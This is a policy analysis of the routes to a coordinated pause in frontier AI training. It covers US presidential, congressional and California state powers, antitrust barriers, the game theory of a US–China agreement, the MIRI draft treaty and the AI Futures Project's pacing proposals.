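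The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and brought forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027. They did not endorse a slowdown, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

If the request happened as VandeHei describes, officials can approach competitors quickly and secretly, without a law or a disaster. That would make a short, quiet pause on a specific topic more likely than public forecasts suggest. VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

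A secret discovery is a much weaker sign of a general pause, because it gives a government reasons to guard the research and to finish it before a rival does. A broad halt to training would also deprive the NSA of better models for its own work. The halt would be hard to hide, because companies would have to explain to investors and customers why no new models were coming.

### Job losses

Large job losses could also trigger a pause, but more slowly. Voters would have to blame AI rather than a weak economy and elect candidates who promised to restrain it, and those candidates would then have to pass a law. Mass unemployment is harder to fix quickly than a software flaw, so the pressure for a pause could last for years and affect every developer at once.

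People angry about layoffs might not demand a pause in training, though. Layoffs come from models that companies already use, and those models would keep working during a pause. Taxes, benefits or limits on replacing workers would address the complaint more directly. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers won limits on port automation in a contract they ratified in early 2025. Neither group stopped anyone from developing the technology. Similarly, anger over risks to minors led Florida to sue OpenAI in June 2026.

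The worst layoffs may also come too late to stop the training that causes them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research before it can do nearly all white-collar work, and its model suggests that progress from the first to the second would be fast. Job losses would matter more if progress were slower, or if a few hard-hit professions organized early. They could also make voters more willing to accept a pause triggered by something else.

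### A decision without an incident

One or two leading companies could simply decide to stop. The clearest example is Anthropic's training delay in November, which Amodei said no incident had prompted. A coordinated pause would need a second company to make a binding commitment as well.

Company leaders moved some way towards a pause in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. ABC News reported that Altman and other executives asked the United Nations to regulate AI later that month. These executives may sincerely want to slow down but still be unwilling to go first. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

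A president can act faster than a group of competitors. The administration set its 90-minute deadline in June after Anthropic had completed testing with the government. Officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order, but Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traced the dispute largely to poor communication and clashing personalities. A similarly personal decision could halt training with almost no warning, and another could restart it just as suddenly.

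## Who could impose a pause in the United States?

President Trump could probably start a short pause within days, because leading developers have already held back models when his administration asked. A pause of a year or more would almost certainly need an act of Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. California could act before Congress, and its laws would reach most of the leading American developers. The companies could also agree to pause without any new law, but they would risk antitrust suits.

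### An agreement among the companies

Any company may stop its own training. Agreeing with a rival to stop together is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about deals to limit output. A joint halt to training would look much like such a deal, since it would delay products that customers want to buy. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses.

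The companies would reply that they had stopped for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is unsafe. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so an agreement on common safety tests would be easier to defend than one on when to train.

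On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The case looks weak if public statements are its only evidence, because rivals can hold the same opinion without having made a deal, and the law generally lets competitors lobby the government together. But a signed promise to stop training would be evidence of a deal.

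Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because sharing test results poses little legal risk but agreeing on a joint training schedule is much riskier. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

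The antitrust agencies can give guidance quickly. In 2020 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer companies' questions about joint COVID-19 projects within a week. But such an answer only tells companies how the agencies intend to act, and subscribers could still sue.

Companies could get stronger protection under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up one such agreement for medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. Officials normally use the law to increase supplies, so using it to hold back a technology would be unusual. Companies would also need the administration's support to get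 this protection.

### The president

No law gives the president a general power to halt AI training. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless argue that the government could already require American companies to pace development, with "essentially no further preparation and little setup time". That is plausible in practice, because only a handful of companies would have to comply and a complete stop is simpler to check than a partial one.

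The legal basis is weaker. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defense contracts first and allocate materials and facilities, and President Biden relied on it for his 2023 order on reporting large training runs. An administration might argue that it can also direct chips away from training, but no court has ruled on that. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions during a declared emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad, so the law fits a foreign government's theft of a model better than an American company's domestic training run.

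Even an order that a court later struck down could cause a short pause. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The government held the mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to seize them. A training stop of that length would be longer than Anthropic's six-week delay and could cover every developer.

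Informal pressure avoids the courts, as with the 90-minute deadline for Anthropic. Trump's June order likewise relies on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government buys AI services and decides on export licenses, so companies have reasons to comply with requests they could legally refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before a release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

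Trump has shown little wish to use this influence to stop training. On September 29 he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They committed their companies to four layers of oversight:

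- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of these commitments requires a company to stop a training run, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

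The accord could still lead indirectly to a stop. The controls cover training as well as finished models, so an auditor might find a problem that a company's board could fix only by interrupting a training run. The interruption would not bind the company's rivals. By early December, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

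A pause that depends on the president's personal influence would also be easy to end. Trump could withdraw a request as quickly as he made it, and a successor would not have to renew it.

### Congress

Congress has the clearest authority to impose a long pause, but it has moved slowly on AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

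The bills became stronger during the fall. In July the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan backed the original FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that it applied to anyone training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, placed heavier duties on larger developers and overrode some state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

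On December 2, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published draft text of the SAFE AI Act, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Like FRONTIER, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

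The table compares these three proposals with the AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the bill's emergency powers.

| Bill | Main power | Could it stop a training run? | How soon after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Government may block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Perhaps, for a model judged dangerous | Probably once the new regulator is running |
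| MONITOR | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Mainly indirectly, by making an unapproved model worthless to sell | Probably once the new regulator is running |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government tests models before internal or outside use and may limit growth in capabilities | Yes | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| AI Kill Switch | Homeland Security may order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm | Perhaps, if the order covers a model still in training | As soon as officials identify such a system |

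Only the SAFE AI draft would clearly let officials slow every leading developer at once. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing frontier models, such as computing power. A bound at or near zero would amount to a pause, though companies would probably argue in court that a power to limit growth does not include a power to stop it.

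The draft's emergency power is faster but narrower. Jacobs describes it as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An official could use it against one company's model while others kept training. To stop all frontier training, officials would need to show that each company's model was dangerous.

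The broader power would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is progressing.

Democratic control will make hearings and votes easier to arrange, but most bills will still need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Congress overrode him once in his first term, on an annual defense bill with wide support in both parties. A pause does not yet have nearly that much support, since SAFE AI has one Republican backer.

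Some Republicans want federal limits. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a compromise is easier to imagine than a law that stops training, because companies would get one set of rules in return for new duties.

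A disaster could shorten this timetable. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The existing drafts would help, since legislators could remove the 18-month wait instead of writing a law from scratch.

### State governments

The Swift Centre's forecasters thought states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a long delay. On December 7, the first day of California's new legislative session, legislators there introduced several bills on frontier AI, which supports the forecasters' view that states are more likely to try. One of the bills, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*.

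AB 1 and SB 27, which California's attorney general sponsors, have better prospects. AB 1 would apply above 10²⁵ FLOP and strengthen the state's existing safety law by placing outside evaluators in the companies, toughening enforcement and adding a section on emergency shutdowns. SB 27 goes much further. It would limit the share of a company's computing used for AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It would also let officials limit how fast or how far capabilities grow.

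The bill would require each large developer to publish a monthly report, open to independent checks, on how it divides its computing among research, reducing risk and serving customers. The governor's emergency office could then adjust the pace, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. If the office cut the research share far enough, several competing companies would have to stop frontier training at the same time, which would be a coordinated pause imposed by one state.

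No law already in force provides for a pause on frontier AI training. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California could act sooner than Congress. An ordinary California bill that the governor signs in the fall of 2027 takes effect on January 1, 2028, and one that passes with two-thirds of each house can take effect immediately. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, the act's main powers would not take effect until July 2028.

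The forecasters still had good reason to doubt that a state could sustain a long delay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, but many of the data centers that train models are elsewhere, and researchers can move. Companies could argue that a state has no legal power to regulate training in another state. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws. The three leading federal bills would not override them, so a state law is somewhat more likely to survive than it would have been a year earlier.

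### A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days

Amodei's main proposal for slowing every company by law is to make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build better ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to distinguish routine uses of AI in research from models that build their successors without human involvement.

Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Suppose, for example, that a company's current model doubles the speed of its research and a new one would triple it. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the current model do work that would take 120 days without AI. The new model would have let them do it in 40 days, so the wait sets them back 20 days. These delays add up with each new model.

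The four-week delay to TED-AI from Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is two days of delay for each day of waiting. The legal version would add about 1.7 or 1.8 days for each day, if the low estimate is for a 60-day wait and the high one is for a 90-day wait. Lengthening the wait therefore keeps adding delay at nearly the same rate, and Lifland recommends a longer wait. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

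These figures are probably too high for any law Congress could pass soon. Lifland assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, and called that assumption generous. No federal bill can take effect that early. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them had to wait. Mowshowitz thinks AI that improves itself could well be less than a year away, in which case a law that took effect in 2028 would come after the period it was meant to cover.

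### Limits on research computing or case-by-case blocking?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about what else the law should do. Amodei would let the government block a training run or a model that reached a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The project prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research.

Case-by-case blocking would target the danger directly. A company with a safe model could continue, and companies would have a reason to improve their security. But officials would have to judge how dangerous each model was, and the methods for doing so are immature. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable but supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgment.

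The wording of the test can make blocking nearly impossible. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that this arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates. In his November essay, Amodei proposed extending the blocking power to training and to a company's internal use of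 its models.

Enforcing a cap on research computing doesn't require judging any particular model. Auditors would count how many chips were used for research, for serving customers and for safety work. They would find it hardest to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would avoid the need for that distinction by making safety work public, so that any advance a company hid in it would also help the company's rivals.

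A percentage cap allows more research as a company adds chips. A company limited to using 5% of its computing for research would have four times as much research computing once it had four times as many chips. Regulators would have to cut the limit to 1.25% to keep research computing level. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the limits as measured capabilities changed, which brings back some of the judgment that a cap was supposed to avoid. The commentator Roon liked AB 1 but worried about percentage caps in SB 27.

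The choice between blocking orders and a research cap affects the odds of a coordinated pause more than the exact wording of either. A blocking order stops one company and gives its rivals a reason to keep going, unless officials issue several orders at once. A research cap binds every large developer from the same day, and regulators can tighten it until frontier training stops. Of the proposals now before legislators, the SAFE AI draft and SB 27 include such limits, while the revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR rely mainly on blocking orders.

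## Could the United States and China agree to pause together?

Neither government has committed to limiting AI training, and a joint pause currently looks unlikely. In 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure restricts AI development. A pause would appeal to both governments much more if their leaders believed that advanced AI endangered even the country that built it, and if each could catch the other cheating in time to respond.

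### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping held three summits in 2026. They discussed AI regulation at the first, in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Before the second, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

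China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade negotiators can offer tariff cuts or chips in exchange for limits on AI, but they have less experience with inspections, which a pause would need.

The clearest written commitments date from Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to a communication channel for AI incidents.

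ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which is nearly identical apart from Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither version defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or mentions training.

ChinaTechNews compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that hotline. Less than two months later, after almost five years of talks, they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but both kept building missiles. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a war, but it does not limit what either side builds.

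The third summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish guardrails and talked about superintelligence without defining it. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

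Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could still accept a deal with China alone, but a long pause would eventually have to cover other countries too.

A day later, after returning from Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even a binding version would restrict only how armed forces use finished models, not how models are trained.

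### Chinese views on limits

Chinese officials can endorse "human control" without naming anything a developer must stop doing. Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That limit would affect automated AI research, but people could still approve each new training run.

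Chinese academics have also been hopeful about the talks. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had helped make discussion of the subject more pragmatic.

Others distrust American motives. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and they expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. They would probably see an American offer to pause as an attempt to keep China in second place.

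### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
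- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails includes a halt to training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the British effort needs the support of both the United States and China. China could probably accept language about human control, which Xi already uses, so Trump's opposition to global rules looks like the larger obstacle. G20 declarations are also not legally binding. The third guardrail could still help with a later pause, because inspectors would need the same access to companies.

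The table separates these measures from a commitment to stop training.

| Measure | Published terms? | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue (September 2026) | Yes, from both governments | Nothing |
| US–China incident channel (September 2026) | Yes, from both governments | Nothing |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | No | Unclear |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | No | Military use of AI |
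| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | An outline | Developers' safety practices and secrecy |

### Why both might race when both would rather pause

A simple model shows why a deal is hard. Suppose that each country loses 1 point by delaying the benefits of AI. A country that races while its rival pauses gains 4 points, and the rival loses 4. If either country races, both face an expected loss from a possible catastrophe. That loss is 3 points in the first version of the model and 8 in the second. The numbers are illustrative. Each cell gives the American score, then the Chinese one.

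| What the countries do | Catastrophe loss of 3 | Catastrophe loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| The United States pauses, China races | −7, 1 | −12, −4 |
| The United States races, China pauses | 1, −7 | −4, −12 |
| Both race | −3, −3 | −8, −8 |

When the loss is 3, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Racing gets it 1 instead of −1 if China pauses, and −3 instead of −7 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get −3, although both would have preferred the −1 of a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

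When the loss is 8, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races (−8 versus −12), but pausing is now the best reply to a rival that pauses (−1 versus −4). This is an assurance game, in which each country will keep a pause if it trusts the other to do the same. With these numbers, a country does better on average by pausing if the other is more than 57% likely to pause (4 ÷ 7).

In general, if its rival is pausing, a country prefers to keep pausing too when its expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of racing alone plus the harm from delay. In the example, that threshold is 4 + 1 = 5, so the loss of 8 is large enough and the loss of 3 is not. If a government thinks the catastrophe loss is smaller than the harm from delay, it will not want a pause even with perfect enforcement.

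Greater fear of a catastrophe therefore moves countries towards the assurance game. The payoff from racing alone also depends on whether leaders expect the winner to control a superintelligence. The prize is enormous if they do, but if they expect the winner to lose control of it, getting there first brings little advantage and the expected loss is higher.

Better detection can have the same effect even if neither side becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Suppose each side would catch a secret training program 75% of the time, early enough to resume its own work and cancel the cheater's advantage. The average advantage from cheating then falls from 4 points to 1. Even with a catastrophe loss of only 3, keeping the pause is the better choice, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. At a 50% chance of detection, keeping the pause and cheating are equally good choices.

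A pause would affect the two countries differently because the United States is ahead. It would protect the American lead but stop the United States from using it, while China would have to give up the chance to catch up. Faster AI progress makes a pause harder for both to agree to, because a country that cheated would need less time to gain a decisive advantage and inspectors would have less time to catch it.

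### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extinction risk from AI, produced the most detailed public design for a joint halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The proposed agreement would work in five steps.

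1. **Set up a council.** The United States and China would be its first members. The council would make decisions by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement.
2. **Limit training.** Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
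3. **Register the chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
4. **Restrict research.** Members would ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. They would still allow specialized AI, such as software for self-driving cars.
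5. **Enforce the rules.** Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions first, and members could then act to disrupt a dangerous project.

The draft's training limit is far below the current frontier. GPT-4, released in 2023, used an estimated 21 times as much computation as the limit would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

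The chip limit makes the training limit enforceable. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them at half their peak speed do about 8 × 10¹⁵. They would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to break the ban much sooner would need a cluster large enough to require registration, or many small ones linked together.

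Without the research ban, limits on chips and training would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today (3⁵ = 243). That is more than ten times the estimated computation used to train GPT-4.

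The research ban is also the hardest part to check, because new ideas don't show up in electricity use. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and on the small number of people with the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That small number helps less than it did in 2025, because AI models now do a growing share of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of AI development, governments would need more intrusive measures to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones.

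The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. One possible condition for lifting them is a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, aims to slow frontier AI development through an international effort, as part of a broader set of policies. Lifland and colleagues explain that in this scenario, countries coordinate before they adopt serious regulation at home.

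The same group later designed pacing rules for the United States, and it considers them promising for international use too, with some changes. Adapted to two countries, they could work like this:

1. Both governments would order a full stop as a stopgap.
2. Training would resume, either under limits on research computing or with only older models allowed to help with AI research.
3. Officials would measure capabilities with a common index, partly based on private tests that companies could not practice for. They would tighten or loosen the limits according to the results.
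4. A cap on each company's risk would replace those limits once outside experts could assess risk reliably.

Lifland thinks reducing risk to a very low level would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably could not do it alone.

### What each design asks the two countries to give up

The table compares the MIRI draft with Plan A under the rules above.

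| | MIRI draft | Plan A with the project's pacing rules |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier models | None until the ban ends | None at first, then slower progress |
| AI research | Ban on work that advances general AI | Legal, but with less computing or older models |
| Data centers | Every large cluster under monitoring | Audits of how companies use their computing |
| Length | Potentially decades | Many years |

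The United States would give up more under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. China would give up the chance to overtake the United States and would have to open its data centers to foreign monitoring. Each would also need to trust that the other had no hidden chips. In return, each would get a veto, so neither could loosen the rules alone.

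Pacing rules may be harder for two rivals to agree on than a pause, even though they would let companies keep improving their models. Inspectors would have a simple test for a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computing. If the rules instead divided computing among research, safety work and customer service, the two sides could argue about what belongs in each category. Governments would also have to keep renegotiating the limits as capabilities grew, and each would suspect the other of seeking an advantage.

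### Who should move first?

Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then make a determined effort to negotiate with China. The deal could be either Plan A or the MIRI draft, which he calls "Plan S". The domestic pause would gain time and show that the United States was serious. It would be more convincing than a promise to pause, which China could ignore, because American companies would give up money and part of their lead. In the model, this should raise China's estimate of the chance that the United States would keep to a joint pause.

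A domestic pause would also slow China somewhat because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The main objection is that the United States would give up what it wanted to offer in negotiations. China could welcome the American pause, catch up and only then agree to talk. If China seems determined to race, Lifland's fallback, known as Plan B, is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing the race, and to try to slow China down.

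Negotiating first, as in Plan A, avoids that risk because neither country stops until the other has agreed to. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual version of their draft that starts with transparency and confidence-building. The September dialogue and incident channel loosely resemble those first steps.

The drawback is that negotiations could take years. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Talks that began in January 2027 and took as long would end in 2036, and companies could keep training until then. Countries would also be installing more chips, which inspectors would later have to find.

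Amodei's three-step plan puts agreement with authoritarian governments last. Export controls fit this approach, since fewer advanced chips in China could let American companies slow down more without losing their lead. The United States could also offer to relax the controls as part of a deal.

But those controls can make a deal harder to reach. The United States tightened its limits on chip exports shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and disputes over them remained unresolved afterwards, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the threats to the countries' improved relations. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further curbs will only push its companies towards self-sufficiency. If China made all its own AI chips, foreign inspectors would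 find it harder to count them.

Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to accept their draft agreement. The record of nuclear treaties supports some pessimism. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. A permanent ban on superintelligence would fail if even one country built it.

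A pause of a year or two would only have to make cheating too slow or risky to be worthwhile, so it would not need such a perfect record. Leaders' views can also change quickly. In 2026, the Trump administration went from dismantling safety rules to ordering models off the market. There is good evidence that the two countries would not agree to a pause now, but much weaker evidence that they would still refuse after a serious disaster.

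### Why the Swift Centre forecasters disagreed

According to Oscar, much of the Swift Centre panel's disagreement about longer delays came from different views on how likely a US–China deal was and how quickly China would catch up.

The forecasters disagreed most clearly about whether a one-year delay would continue, with estimates of the chance that it would last two years ranging from 17% to 80%. Given the size of its lead, the United States might manage most of the first year without China. During the second year, American leaders would probably need a deal with China or evidence that it was catching up slowly.

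The panel put the chance of a delay of at least a year at 19%. Multiplying that by the lowest answer gives about a 3% chance of a two-year delay (0.19 × 0.17), and multiplying it by the highest gives about 15% (0.19 × 0.80). These are not the forecasters' own estimates, since each had a different estimate for the first year, but they show how much the chance of a long delay depends on China.

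## How much AI progress would continue during a pause?

If a pause limited only the size of training runs, AI would probably keep improving at half to two-thirds of its usual rate, because developers would keep getting more out of the same amount of computation. If the pause also limited the computing available for research, progress might slow to between a quarter and a third of the usual rate.

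Leakage is the frontier progress that continues despite a pause. It can come from better methods, developers in countries that have not joined, and secret projects. Outside developers would matter a great deal if only the United States paused, but much less for the first couple of years if China paused too. A secret project would probably contribute little at first, though it would become harder to find each year.

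### Developers outside the pause

American models have recently pulled further ahead of Chinese ones on at least one widely used measure, testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. On December 8 the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap was only 4 points in January, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, giving more weight to unpublished questions and complex agent tasks, where Chinese models are weaker. That change explains part of the increase but probably not all of it, since 虎嗅 also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month after a burst of American releases.

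By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. The 18-point gap is about 28% of Fable 5.2's score. The choice of test could account for much of the disagreement, because percentage gaps look small on tests where every leading model scores close to the maximum.

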